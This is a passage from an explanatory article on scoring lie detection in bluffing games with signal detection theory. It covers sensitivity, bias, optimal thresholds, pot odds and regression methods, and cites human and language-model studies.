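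Suppose A gives a probability for each of the 200 claims and challenges whenever it is 60 per cent or more.

| A's stated probability of a lie | Lies | Truths | Hit rate at this level or above | False-alarm rate at this level or above | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100% | 18 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 1.28 |
| 60–79% | 12 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.28 |
| 40–59% | 12 | 17 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 1.29 |
| 20–39% | 12 | 39 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.28 |
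| 0–19% | 6 | 70 | 1 | 1 | – |

The second row is A's actual record. The fourth is the record A would have had by challenging at 20 per cent instead of 60, and it is identical to B's.

The probabilities don't need to be accurate for this purpose. A caller who says 90 per cent when the true probability is 60 still gets full credit if lies tend to receive higher numbers than truths. But the tester has to ask about every claim, including the ones that look innocent, before the cards are turned over. Asking may also change how the caller plays, so it is worth running some games without the question and comparing the challenge rates. Ratings also reduce the need for corrections, which is another reason Hautus recommends them. If one level of the scale gives a rate of zero, the analyst can merge it with its neighbour.

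The area under the ROC curve is the chance that the caller would give a higher probability of lying to a randomly chosen lie than to a randomly chosen truth, so 0.5 means no skill and 1 means perfect separation. Joining A's points with straight lines gives an area of 0.80, which is slightly too low because the true curve bows above the lines. For bell curves of equal width with a d′ of 1.28, the area is 0.82.

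### When lies vary more than truths

All of A's rows give about the same d′, as they should if the two bell curves have the same width. But the curves may differ in width. Some lies are blatant and others look just like honest play, whereas true claims could be much more alike, which would make the lie curve wider than the truth curve.

The check is to plot z(H) against z(F) for each level of the scale. Under the theory the points fall on a straight line, and its slope is the standard deviation of the truth curve divided by that of the lie curve. A slope of 1 means equal widths. The area under the fitted curve is

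area = Φ(intercept / √(1 + slope²))

For example, a caller's line might have an intercept of 1 and a slope of 0.6. At a strict threshold with 10 per cent false alarms, the hit rate is 0.59 and d′ is 1.51. At an eager threshold with 50 per cent false alarms, the hit rate is 0.84 and d′ is 1.00. d′ has fallen by a third even though the caller's perception is the same.

If we had only A's and B's challenges, their tie at 1.28 would depend on the assumption of equal widths. With a slope of 0.6 for both, A's area would be 0.75 and B's 0.86, and B would be clearly the better judge. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that yes-or-no data can't show whether the assumption holds. Testing it requires ratings, or the same caller playing at several thresholds.

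Some researchers try to avoid the assumption with A′ ("A-prime"), an estimate of the area from a single hit rate and false-alarm rate. When H is at least as large as F,

A′ = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]

A and B both score 0.81. The formula gets an area from one point, which doesn't determine a curve, so it has to assume a shape for the rest. Even so, people often call it non-parametric because it contains no bell curves and works when a rate is zero. More generally, every accuracy measure computed from a single pair of rates implies a theory, including those advertised as free of theory, according to *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026), the Open Encyclopedia entry that supplied the face-memory example.

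The effect of this assumption is easy to see when challenges are rare. If there are no false alarms, the formula reduces to 0.75 + H/4. A caller who makes one challenge in 200 claims and happens to be right therefore gets an A′ of about 0.75, halfway between no skill and perfection. Stanislaw and Todorov cite work by Donaldson suggesting that A′ may do better than d′ when the two distributions are normal but unequal in width. They also cite Macmillan and Creelman's case against using A′, and prefer the area under the ROC curve estimated from ratings when ratings are available.

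### Fitting the full model to language models

It is not known how often the curves are unequal for language models that call bluffs, but *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a result from another task. Three small open-weight models answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures, for 168,000 trials in all. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. Two of the three models had been trained to follow instructions. Correct answers counted as signals and wrong answers as noise. The evidence was the average log-probability the model gave to the words of its own answer, which was read from inside the model rather than stated by it.

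The slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature. At a temperature of 1, it was between 0.54 and 0.63 for the instruction-trained models and about 0.8 for the other model. A slope of about 0.8 is also typical of human memory experiments. If bluff-calling produced similar slopes, d′ from a single threshold would be a poor way to compare a model that rarely challenges with one that often does.

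These figures may be unreliable. The paper also fits the ratio of the two widths directly, which by its own definition should match the slope. For the model without instruction training, the slope on one question set was 0.78 but the fitted ratio was 1.17, so the two values imply that different curves are wider. Cacioli attributes the mismatch in the other two models to curves that aren't quite normal. A human check also found that the automatic marking had missed about 30 per cent of correct answers, so many answers marked wrong were right.

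Cacioli tested whether temperature changes only the threshold, leaving sensitivity alone, and found that it changed both. As temperature went from 0.1 to 2.0, c rose, meaning that the models became less liberal, and the area under the curve rose by between 0.07 and 0.15. The models hadn't gained knowledge, and one of them fell from 59 per cent correct answers to 34 per cent on the same questions. Higher temperatures changed which answers the models gave and spread out the log-probabilities, so the remaining correct answers stood out more from the wrong ones.

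In a bluffing game, the caller's temperature can change the reasoning that the model writes before deciding, and it adds randomness to the decision, but it can't change the claim, which has already been made. For a model that answers "challenge" or "pass" straight away, more randomness pulls the hit and false-alarm rates towards 50 per cent and lowers d′, whereas the area rose in Cacioli's experiment. With or without written reasoning, a model run at two temperatures is best scored as two callers.

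Instructions did not move the threshold any better. With people, researchers can trace the curve by asking for cautious answers in one session and bold ones in another. When Cacioli told the instruction-trained models to be conservative, c moved by 0.11 at most, sensitivity fell, and the models refused to answer 8 to 11 per cent of the questions. A tester who tells a model to challenge only when it is sure should check that the false-alarm rate drops and that the points still lie on the curve drawn from the model's stated probabilities.

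## Finding the threshold that the stakes call for

A caller who seldom challenges may be timid, or may be playing a game in which wrong challenges are heavily penalized. The criterion c can't distinguish these cases, because it measures bias from a neutral point that is optimal only when lies and truths are equally common and mistakes about each matter equally. Few games meet those conditions, so a good caller will usually have some bias. A tester needs to know whether that bias fits the lie rate and the stakes.

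### The best β

Suppose the caller has weighed all the evidence and puts the chance of a lie at p. With costs written as positive numbers, a challenge pays on average

p × (value of a hit) − (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

and letting the claim pass pays

(1 − p) × (value of a correct rejection) − p × (cost of a miss)

Rearranging, the challenge pays more when

p / (1 − p) > (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

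The top of the fraction is what the decision is worth if the claim is true, and the bottom is what it is worth if the claim is a lie. These can be called the stakes on truths and the stakes on lies. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a lie after seeing the evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Dividing both sides by the odds beforehand gives the likelihood ratio at which the caller should start to challenge:

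best β = (share of truths / share of lies) × (stakes on truths / stakes on lies)

Since β = e^(c × d′), the best criterion is

best c = ln(best β) / d′

Michael Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* gives the same derivation and points out that the effects of the lie rate and the stakes on the criterion add together. These effects can also oppose each other. Bombs in luggage are very rare, which favours flagging fewer bags at screening, but missing a bomb is a disaster, which favours flagging more.

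A caller who can estimate p doesn't need β and can challenge when p exceeds the stakes on truths divided by the sum of the two stakes. With even stakes, that threshold is 50 per cent.

Callers A and B, who had the same d′ of 1.28, judged 140 truths and 60 lies, so the odds of a truth were 2.33 to 1. With even stakes, the best β is also 2.33 and the best c is 0.66. A's c of 0.64 is almost exactly right, but B is far too eager to call lies, with a c of −0.64. B's β is 0.44, which would be right if the stakes on lies were 5.3 times those on truths. The table shows the points each would lose per 100 claims if only errors affected the score.

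| | Caller A | Caller B | Best threshold for their d′ | Never challenging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every error costs 1 point | 22 | 38 | 22 | 30 |
| A miss costs 5 points, a false alarm 1 | 82 | 50 | 50 | 150 |

A is the more accurate caller in both rows, but B does much better in the lower one. Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, simulated a similar conflict between accuracy and payoff. Correct answers earned 10 points, false alarms lost 15 and misses lost 1. Signals appeared on half the trials, and d′ was 2. A neutral observer was right 84 per cent of the time and earned 7.1 points per decision, while an observer with a c of 0.4 was right 82 per cent of the time but earned 7.5. When the share of signals was the only reason for a bias, the most accurate threshold also earned the most points.

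### Pot odds

In poker, the size of the bet sets the stakes. Suppose the pot holds P chips and the claimant bets b. If the caller's hand beats every bluff and loses to every other bet, calling wins P + b against a bluff and loses b otherwise. Folding counts as zero, because the chips that the caller has already put in are gone either way. If q is the chance of a bluff, calling is better when q(P + b) > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to

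q > b / (P + 2b)

Poker players call this pot odds. To break even on calling a bet the size of the pot, the caller needs a one in three chance that the bet is a bluff. The last column below shows the best criterion for a caller with a d′ of 1 when 30 per cent of bets of each size are bluffs.

| Size of the bet | Chance of a bluff needed to call | Best c |
|---|---|---|
| Half the pot | 25% | −0.25 |
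| The pot | 33% | +0.15 |
| Twice the pot | 40% | +0.44 |

So a caller should call small bets more readily than big ones. The chance of a bluff needed to justify a call never reaches 50 per cent, however big the bet, because the caller also stands to win what was already in the pot. If the caller's hand could lose even to a bluff, q has to be the chance of winning instead of the chance of a bluff. The calculation also assumes a fixed bluffing rate, although opponents who notice that a caller is reluctant can bluff more.

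### Stakes that change during a game

In two-player Cheat, the stakes are roughly even whatever the size of the pile, since one player's extra cards are the other's advantage. With five players, picking up the pile hurts the caller more than making one of four opponents pick it up helps, so the best β is higher. The best β drops to zero when the claimant in a two-player game lays down their last cards, because the caller has already lost if the claim is true, so a challenge can't make things worse.

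The threshold is harder to work out in Liar's Bar, where each player has their own revolver. Zeng and Rudzicz give the chance that it fires on the k-th pull as 1/(7 − k). Suppose two players are left, and the caller has survived four pulls while the claimant hasn't pulled yet. A false alarm gives the caller a 1 in 2 chance of being shot, and a hit gives the claimant a 1 in 6 chance. Counting only the next pull, the stakes on truths are three times those on lies, so the caller should call only if the chance of a lie is at least 75 per cent. If the revolvers were swapped, 25 per cent would be enough.

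But this treats passing as safe. Under the video game's rules, as *How to Play Liar's Deck (From Liar's Bar)* sets them out, a round ends only with a challenge, forced if necessary, so somebody pulls a trigger every round. With two players left, passing only postpones this. A caller who expects to lose half of the rounds that continue should therefore challenge whenever a lie is more likely than not, regardless of each revolver's chance of firing. With four players, a pass may shift the danger to someone else. If the caller would pull the trigger only one time in four after passing, and doesn't care which opponent pulls it otherwise, they should challenge only when the chance of a lie is above 75 per cent.

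The value of a correct rejection is the hardest of the four payoffs to determine because it depends on the rest of the game. An analyst can estimate it by playing out the game many times from each branch. A tester who controls the rules can avoid the problem by awarding a fixed number of points for each of the four outcomes.

### A weak caller needs a stronger bias

The best c depends on the caller's skill, although the best β doesn't. With 30 per cent lies and even stakes, the best c is 0.34 for a caller with a d′ of 2.5 and 1.69 for one with a d′ of 0.5. Because the weaker caller's evidence is so poor, they do best by challenging only about 4 claims in 100, even though that would look timid in a log.

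Lynn and Barrett plot the best c for every d′ as a "line of optimal response". They call the approach "utilized" signal detection theory because it adds utility (what each outcome is worth) to the usual measures. They tested it on people who earned points over 178 trials by judging facial expressions. One group of 67 was penalized heavily for misses, and another of 75 saw few of the expressions they were looking for. In both groups, people with a lower d′ tended to have a more extreme c, and those closer to the line earned more points. The correlation between distance from the line and points was −0.81 in the first group and −0.50 in the second.

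When a caller has a low d′, an extreme c may be a sensible allowance for that weakness rather than a second weakness. A moderate c can mean that the caller reads opponents badly and also challenges too often.

### Scoring the bias

The simplest score for bias is the caller's c minus the best c for that caller's d′. A negative score means the caller is too eager to call. At even stakes, the score is −0.02 for A and −1.30 for B. Lynn and Barrett instead use the shortest distance from the caller's point to the line of best c values, because both d′ and c contain measurement error.

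Either distance becomes misleading when d′ is close to zero. At a d′ of 0.1, the best c in this example is 8.5, so a caller who never challenged in a log of ordinary length could appear to be far from the best threshold while losing almost nothing. A better headline score is the payoff lost to bias:

payoff lost = payoff at the best c for the caller's d′ − payoff at the caller's own c

Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, set out the expected payoff for any threshold. With H and F as the hit and false-alarm rates, the payoff per claim is

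lie rate × [H × value of a hit − (1 − H) × cost of a miss] + truth rate × [(1 − F) × value of a correct rejection − F × cost of a false alarm]

We can calculate the payoff at the best threshold by setting H to Φ(d′/2 − c) and F to Φ(−d′/2 − c), using the best c. With a one-point penalty per error, A loses almost nothing to bias and B loses 16 points per 100 claims. Small misplacements of the threshold have little effect on the payoff, and if A's c were 0.3 below the best value, A would lose less than one point per 100 claims. The comparison uses the caller's own d′, so it doesn't penalize weak perception a second time.

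The best c is an estimate because it depends on d′. A's d′ could plausibly lie between 0.86 and 1.71, which puts the best c between 0.99 and 0.50, with the higher d′ giving the lower c. An analyst who resamples games to get confidence intervals should recalculate both the best c and the caller's own c in each resample. Where the stakes vary, the analyst should calculate the payoff lost at each level of stakes and add up the results.

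### Folding to a trustworthy face

Callers can also move their threshold for reasons unrelated to the odds. In *Human Wagering Behavior Depends on Opponents' Faces*, Schlicht, Shimojo and colleagues (2010) gave 14 novices 300 hands of a simplified Texas Hold'em poker. In each hand, the player had already put in 100 chips and the opponent bet 5,000. The player saw their own two cards and a picture of the opponent, then called or folded. Folding lost the 100 chips, and calling won or lost 5,000. Players got no feedback. The break-even chance of winning was 49 per cent. The pot-odds formula gives the same figure for 200 chips in the pot and 4,900 more to call.

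The pictures showed 100 faces, each altered to produce an untrustworthy, a neutral and a trustworthy version. The researchers matched the value of the hands across the three versions, with half the hands in each worth calling. They told players that opponents might have different styles but didn't mention faces. The opponents bet at random, whatever cards they held.

Players called 4.5 percentage points less often than their own average against trustworthy faces, 1.7 points more often against neutral faces and 2.8 points more often against untrustworthy ones. The difference between trustworthy and neutral faces was statistically significant, but the difference between trustworthy and untrustworthy faces was not quite (p = 0.06). Players called half the time against neutral and untrustworthy faces when calling was worth 0 chips on average, but against trustworthy faces only when it was worth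 about 300. This raised their threshold for calling from a 50 to a 53 per cent chance of winning.

The face gave no information about the opponent's cards. Players responded about as sharply to differences between good and bad hands with every type of face, as far as a sample of 14 could show, but they set a higher threshold for calling a trustworthy-looking opponent. This lost them chips. Folding a hand worth 300 chips left a player 400 worse off, because folding also lost 100. Players' error rate was about 2.5 percentage points higher against trustworthy faces than against neutral ones. The higher threshold could have been profitable if trustworthy-looking people really did bluff less.

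### Wrong beliefs or different values

Schlicht and colleagues offer two explanations. Players may have believed that trustworthy-looking opponents bet with better hands, in which case folding more was reasonable, or they may have become more averse to losses. In a model fitted to the choices, players weighted losses 1.14 times as heavily as gains against trustworthy faces, compared with 1.04 for neutral and 1.00 for untrustworthy ones. The experiment couldn't distinguish between the two explanations, because either would make players fold more.

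General risk aversion is a less convincing explanation. A risk-averse caller leans towards folding because a fold has a certain result. But the amounts at stake were the same for every face, so a constant dislike of risk should have raised all three thresholds. The players' pay also allows a rough check on their risk aversion. The researchers picked one hand at random and paid $15 if the player had called and won, $5 if they had called and lost, and $10 if they had folded. Someone who valued money by its square root would have needed a 57 per cent chance of winning to call. Against neutral faces, players needed about 50 per cent, as someone indifferent to risk would.

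The same ambiguity affects any score for bias. At even stakes, B's record fits with a caller who thinks 69 per cent of claims are lies. It fits equally well with one who knows the figure is 30 per cent but minds a miss about five times as much as a false alarm.

Callers often have good reason to be unsure of the lie rate. Suppose A starts out believing that 50 per cent of claims are lies, gives that belief as much weight as 20 observed claims, and then sees the cards behind 20 more, of which 6 are lies. A should now estimate a lie rate of 40 per cent, for which the best c is 0.32 instead of 0.66. A would seem too eager to challenge given the true lie rate, but would have reasoned correctly from the evidence. The estimate can be even further off when some cards stay hidden. A caller in Cheat sees the cards only after a challenge, and 68 per cent of A's challenges caught a lie. If A took that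 as the lie rate for all claims, the estimate would be more than twice the true rate.

Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, add other possible causes, including overconfidence in one's own d′, slow learning and a wish to be right even when that doesn't increase the reward. Several of these would leave the threshold too close to neutral, as studies of people often find. In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, with about 200 people in each condition, participants moved their thresholds in the right direction but never as far as the rewards or the odds justified.

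To find the cause, Locke and Robinson suggest asking people after each block how common each kind of stimulus was, and measuring how they value rewards with a separate set of lottery choices. In a bluffing game, the tester can also tell the caller the lie rate. If the threshold then moves to the right place, a wrong belief about that rate was probably the cause.

### Language models and stated stakes

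A language model won't necessarily use the payoffs it is told about. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested models that could either answer a question or decline, a choice that calls for the same calculation. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and declining earns nothing, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). The models kept answering hard questions as the penalty rose, and their average scores fell below zero.

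Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with a rule that stated the required probability. Adding an instruction to reply with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstentions from 20 to 91 per cent. With that instruction included, raising the required probability from 50 to 90 per cent lowered abstentions by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised them. The models barely responded to the required probability even when the prompt included the probability that their answer was right. Larger models may do better. Moon cites earlier work in which four frontier models abstained more as the requirement rose, though at 75 and 90 per cent they still scored worse than if they had always abstained. In a bluffing test, the wording of the choice between "challenge" and "pass" could likewise matter more than the penalty, so the tester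 should keep the wording fixed while changing the penalty.

Models can also overreact to a stated lie rate. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open models and their post-trained versions (further trained as assistants) whether texts were by a human or an AI, and told them how common each kind was. The original models adjusted to these rates less than an ideal observer would, while most of the post-trained ones adjusted more.

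In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 44 open models whether using a particular tool made sense in a described situation. Most of the models with a well-measured criterion were too reluctant to say yes, but two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model fell on opposite sides of neutral. The researchers then trained four models to act more readily, which did not significantly change their sensitivity. On other tests, accuracy rose for models that had started out too reluctant and fell for those that had been too eager. In a bluffing game, a prompt that encourages challenges could likewise help some models and hurt others, even if it leaves every model's d′ unchanged.

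## Separating card counting from reading the opponent

A caller can have a high d′ without knowing anything about the opponent. Suppose two people play Liar's Dice with five dice each and no wild faces, and one of them opens every round with a bid of three fours without looking at their dice. The other player, the caller, challenges with no fours or one four and raises with two. Rounds in which the caller has three or more fours don't count, because the bid is then provably true. This rule challenges 92 per cent of the false bids and 49 per cent of the true ones, which gives a d′ of 1.40. The caller has played sensibly, but only by counting the fours in their own hand. To find out whether a caller can tell when someone is bluffing, the tester has to separate the evidence in the caller's dice from everything else.

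### Three sources of evidence

Take a round in which the caller holds one four. The bid of three fours is true if the bidder has at least two among their five dice, and the chance of that is

1 − (5/6)⁵ − 5 × (1/6) × (5/6)⁴ = 0.196

So the dice alone make the bid true 19.6 per cent of the time.

The second source of evidence is what the bid means coming from this opponent. Most people look at their dice before they bid. Suppose the bidder always bids three fours when that would be true, and also does so in 10 per cent of the hands where it would be false. The chance that the bid is true is then

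0.196 / (0.196 + 0.10 × 0.804) = 0.71

If the bidder bluffs in 25 per cent of those hands instead, the bid is about equally likely to be true or false. A caller who only counts dice would challenge both bidders, because they would think each bid 80 per cent likely to be false. A caller who assumes that nobody bluffs would make the opposite mistake and challenge neither.

The third source is talk and behaviour, such as a hesitation, a joke or an answer to a question. If this bidder hesitates twice as often before false bids as before true ones, a hesitation doubles the odds that the bid is false. The table adds up the evidence against the bidder who bluffs in 10 per cent of false hands.

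| Evidence so far | Odds of a lie | Log-odds of a lie | Chance that the bid is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dice | 4.10 | 1.41 | 20% |
| And the bidder's habits | 0.41 | −0.89 | 71% |
| And a hesitation | 0.82 | −0.20 | 55% |

Each step multiplies the odds, so it adds to the log-odds. The steps must not count the same evidence twice. For example, if the bidder hesitates over every high bid, true or false, the hesitation adds no evidence beyond the height of the bid.

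A claim can be unlikely without being suspicious. Oey, Schachner and Vul (2022), in *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents*, had students play a game in which a sender draws ten marbles from a box and reports how many are red. If half the marbles in the box are red, drawing two reds is as unlikely as drawing eight. But when the sender earns points for red marbles, only the report of eight is suspicious, because falsely reporting two would lose the sender points. In their model, the caller weighs how common each true number is, how likely the sender would be to give this report if that number were true, and how a challenge would affect the score. The students considered both the odds and the sender's goals when deciding which reports to reject.

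Knowing how often an opponent bluffs doesn't always raise d′. In the three-fours case, a caller who knows that the bidder bluffs in 10 per cent of false hands has the same information about every such bid. The caller can sensibly let them all pass, but can't pick out the false ones. This knowledge changes c, but it raises d′ only if the bluffing varies with something the caller can see, such as the size of the bid. To recognise an opponent's style in Liar's Dice, Chen and colleagues track how high the opponent bids, how sharply they raise, and how often they challenge low and high bids.

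### Taking the cards out with a regression

A probit regression, which predicts a yes-or-no response on the z scale, can reproduce d′ and c. With lies coded as +½ and truths as −½, the model is

z(chance of a challenge) = −c + d′ × lie status

To take out the cards, the analyst first works out the chance that each claim is true given what the caller could see, without treating the claim itself as evidence. The analyst then converts this to the log-odds of a lie and adds it to the model:

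z(chance of a challenge) = a + b × lie status + w × card log-odds

Here w is how strongly the caller responds to the cards, and b is the caller's sensitivity to false bids beyond what the cards explain. For a pure card counter, b is about zero. If the model already includes the card odds, adding which bids were false doesn't improve its predictions of that caller's challenges.

The invented log below has 400 bids of three fours. The bidder looks at the dice and makes the same bid with every hand, but sounds less confident when the hand is weak. One caller counts dice, another listens to the bidder's voice, and a third does both.

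| | Counter | Listener | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller holds one four: lies challenged, out of 160 | 144 | 107 | 152 |
| Caller holds one four: truths challenged, out of 40 | 36 | 15 | 33 |
| Caller holds two fours: lies challenged, out of 80 | 16 | 53 | 26 |
| Caller holds two fours: truths challenged, out of 120 | 24 | 45 | 13 |
| Ordinary d′ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.21 |
| Sensitivity beyond the cards (b) | 0 | about 0.75 | about 0.75 |
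| Response to the cards (w) | about 1.2 | about 0 | about 1.2 |

The counter and the listener have the same d′, but the regression distinguishes them. The counter challenges 90 per cent of bids when holding one four and 20 per cent when holding two, whether or not the bids are true.

The third caller's figures show that b can't be subtracted from d′ to find the contribution of the cards, because the two are in different units. Ordinary d′ treats variation in challenging caused by the caller's own hand as noise, while b is measured against the noise left after the model accounts for the hand. Even with 400 bids, the 95 per cent interval around each b is about 0.3 either way, and it is wider if bids from the same game resemble one another.

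A positive b can appear even when the caller didn't read the opponent, because the card odds may be incomplete. If the caller remembers cards from earlier in the game that the calculation left out, b may include the effect of that memory. A straight-line effect of the log-odds may also fit the caller badly. If there are few combinations of bid and hand, the analyst can avoid this problem by giving each combination its own intercept.

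The analyst can separate the opponent's habits from talk by adding a second log-odds, estimated from that opponent's earlier play. Anything left in b then comes from talk and behaviour, or from habits the estimate missed.

Cheat needs an extra assumption because the cards can show how likely the claimant is to hold two sevens, but not whether the claimant chose to play them. One solution is to use the probability that the claimant could have told the truth, and leave the choice to the part of the model that deals with habits.

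### How much of the evidence did the caller use?

A caller's sensitivity can also be compared with that of an ideal observer who judges the same claims. In the log above, a caller using only the dice does best by challenging every bid when holding one four and none when holding two. This catches 160 of the 240 lies, with 40 false alarms from 160 truths, for a d′ of 1.11. The counter's 0.75 is 68 per cent of this. The caller who both counts and listens scores 109 per cent, and can exceed 100 per cent because listening adds evidence that the dice-only observer lacks.

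The percentage therefore means little unless the tester says what the ideal observer knows. *Designing good deception*, an earlier paper on the model used by Oey and colleagues, compares that model with one that doesn't reason about the opponent's mind and one that knows the opponent perfectly. A tester can likewise report a caller's score against both an observer that uses only the cards and one that knows the claimant's true bluffing rates.

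*Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues* (Zheng, Rozenkrantz and Sharot, 2024) measured such a gap in a card game without any talk. The player and a partner saw the same seven cards, some red and some blue. A computer picked one at random for each of them, and each reported its colour. Blue beat red, so anyone with a red card had a reason to lie. The player then rated the partner's honesty but never learned whether the partner had lied. A report of blue deserved more suspicion when most of the seven cards were red.

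The researchers fitted one regression to the players' suspicion and another to whether the partner had lied. In three experiments with about 100 people each, the players' average d′ was 0.94, 0.83 and 0.77. The second regression scored 1.44, 1.56 and 1.70, so people reached between 45 and 65 per cent of its sensitivity. This model combined four cues in a simple sum and had learned from the right answers, which the players never saw, so it was not strictly an ideal observer.

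Players were more suspicious in rounds where they had lied themselves, although their own lying was not evidence about the partner. Zheng and colleagues attribute part of the gap to this habit. Their evidence is weak, because the habit had only a small effect on suspicion and players who relied on it more did not have a noticeably lower d′. The evidence on card odds is stronger, since players who gave them more weight had a clearly higher d′.

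*Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) compared language models' stated beliefs with those of an ideal observer. Three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters played Liar's Dice with one die each and, at every decision, gave the probability of each number on the opponent's die. The ideal observer assumed that the opponent played an equilibrium strategy. On average, the models misplaced 22 to 31 per cent of the probability. A belief that was right at the player's first decision and never changed would have misplaced only 13 to 19 per cent.

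That comparison favours the fixed belief, which is perfect at every first decision. At later decisions, the fixed belief misplaced 43 to 54 per cent and the models 37 to 46. Two of the three models did somewhat better than the fixed belief and the third only matched it, so the models learned little from the later bids. The choice of observer also affects these results, because not all of the opponents played the equilibrium strategy, and a model that correctly read one of the others would score worse.

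A caller can also judge the evidence well but act on it badly. In the same Liar's Dice games, one model chose an action that was best under its own stated belief 44 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent by chance. The other two did so 18 and 9 per cent of the time, close to chance. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) separates the two steps by fitting one part of a model to how evidence changes beliefs and another to how beliefs become choices. In a bluffing test, the tester can collect data on both steps by having the caller state a probability before each challenge.

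### RogueAI: evidence that players didn't use

Nobody can calculate an ideal observer for conversation, because the possible cues are endless. But if a simple program can detect the liar from the words, the words must contain evidence of who is lying. *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case from a game with no cards to count, which visitors played at an Italian-language science festival. A player questions two chatbots, both running GPT-4.1, about an incident such as the misuse of an e-mail account. One is instructed to tell the truth and the other may lie. The player can ask each of them up to four questions and then shuts off the one that seems to be lying.

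Players had to choose between two chatbots, one truthful and one deceptive, so chance was 50 per cent. They chose correctly in 235 of 415 sessions, or 56.6 per cent. A logistic regression using only four features of the answers (length, hedging words, question marks and ellipses) reached 75.6 per cent on sessions it had not trained on. The deceptive chatbot hedged in 30 per cent of its answers, against 17 per cent for the truthful one, and asked questions back three times as often. For a choice between two options, d′ is √2 × z(accuracy), which gives about 0.24 for the players and 0.98 for the regression if neither favoured one of the two positions.

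The players' own methods did little to improve their accuracy. In most sessions they asked both chatbots nearly the same questions, but they were no more accurate in those sessions than in the others. Players who used all eight questions were right 56.4 per cent of the time. Those who accused a chatbot directly were right 51 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for those who didn't, though they may have made accusations when they were already struggling.

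The comparison isn't quite fair to the players, who had no training, because the regression learned from hundreds of sessions labelled with the liar's identity. An even simpler rule, choosing the chatbot that used fewer words, was right 60.8 per cent of the time. It was right in only 17 more sessions than the players were, which is too few to show that it is better, and the researchers tried it after the fact.

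Candussio and colleagues suggest that players ignored the most useful cues, but they didn't test this directly. They could test it by fitting the same regression to the players' choices, as Zheng and colleagues did with suspicion. Players may have noticed the hedging and taken it for honesty. The cues may also be specific to GPT-4.1 writing in Italian under these instructions, so a caller who learned them here might do no better against another model.

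### Changing what the caller can see

Regression can only separate sources of evidence that vary independently in the log. An experiment can separate them by design.

**Replaying the same recorded claims** to every caller, from the same positions, ensures that differences between their scores don't come from having faced different opponents. Zheng and colleagues replayed reports from earlier players, but each person in a given experiment judged a different random set, so some may have had easier lies to spot than others. A recorded claimant can't respond to the caller, though. In a live game, a claimant who keeps getting caught may bluff less, and a caller may challenge partly to discourage later bluffs. The recording also stops matching the game once the new caller decides differently from the original one, so each decision has to be treated separately. A replay of RogueAI would test how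 well people judge answers, but not how well they choose questions.

The drop in d′ when the talk is removed shows how much the caller gained from the conversation. It's best to delete the talk from a recording rather than have people play a new game in silence, because bidders may bluff differently when they can't talk. A small drop doesn't prove that the caller ignored the talk, because the bidder's voice and betting habits may give away the same bluffs, and a caller who loses one can still rely on the other. The tester should therefore also measure d′ with both removed.

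**Hiding the history** shows what the caller learned about a particular opponent, but not what the caller already knew about how people usually play. It's easy to do with language models. Zeng and Rudzicz's prompt for Liar's Bar has separate fields for the caller's hand, the plays in the current round and the opponent's past performance, and a tester could blank any one of them. But shortening a prompt may change a model's answers regardless of what is removed. As a control, Kingston and colleagues recommend replacing the history with irrelevant text of the same length, though they did not do this themselves.

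History can also change the threshold without changing sensitivity. In *Looking Into The Past*, Clay, Jimenez-Ruiz and Madhyastha (2026) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash which of 2,384 messages from human games of Avalon were deceptive. Players in Avalon have secret loyalties and discuss whom to trust. When the model could see the earlier conversation, its accuracy rose from 38 to 70 per cent. However, 82 per cent of the messages were true, and balanced accuracy (the average of the hit and correct-rejection rates) rose only from 52.0 to 52.5 per cent.

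| | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| d′ | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| c | −0.59 | +0.73 |

These rates follow from the two accuracy figures and the share of true messages. With the history, the model labelled far fewer messages deceptive. That was sensible, since few messages were deceptive and calling every one true would have scored 82 per cent, but the history hardly helped the model distinguish deceptive messages from true ones.

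Winnings are an even less reliable way to judge the effect of removing information. In Liar's Dice, Chen and colleagues' agent scored 0.22 fewer points per game without its equilibrium strategy and 0.06 fewer without its estimate of the opponent's style. Over 360 games, a difference of 0.06 could easily be chance. The points also depend on how the agent bids, so neither figure measures lie detection.

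The tester can match the card odds by choosing lies and truths that were equally likely given the caller's hand. In the three-fours log, the tester would use as many lies as truths from the hands with one four, and do the same for the hands with two. The counter's d′ is then zero. But if the tester pools the two kinds of hand, the caller who both counts and listens scores only about 0.44, even though b was 0.75, because this caller uses a different threshold for each kind. Scoring each kind separately fixes this. Matching also overrepresents long-shot truths and plausible lies, so the results are weak evidence of how often the caller would be right in a real game.

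**Varying the lie rate** should change the caller's threshold but not d′, as long as the lies themselves stay the same. Zheng and colleagues raised the share of lies from about 25 per cent in their first experiment to 50 per cent in their second. The hit rate went from 44 to 47 per cent, and the false-alarm rate from 20 to 21 per cent. Players voiced more suspicion overall, mainly because there were more lies to suspect. They had little chance to adjust their thresholds, since nobody told them the lie rate or whether their judgements were right, and accuracy earned them nothing.

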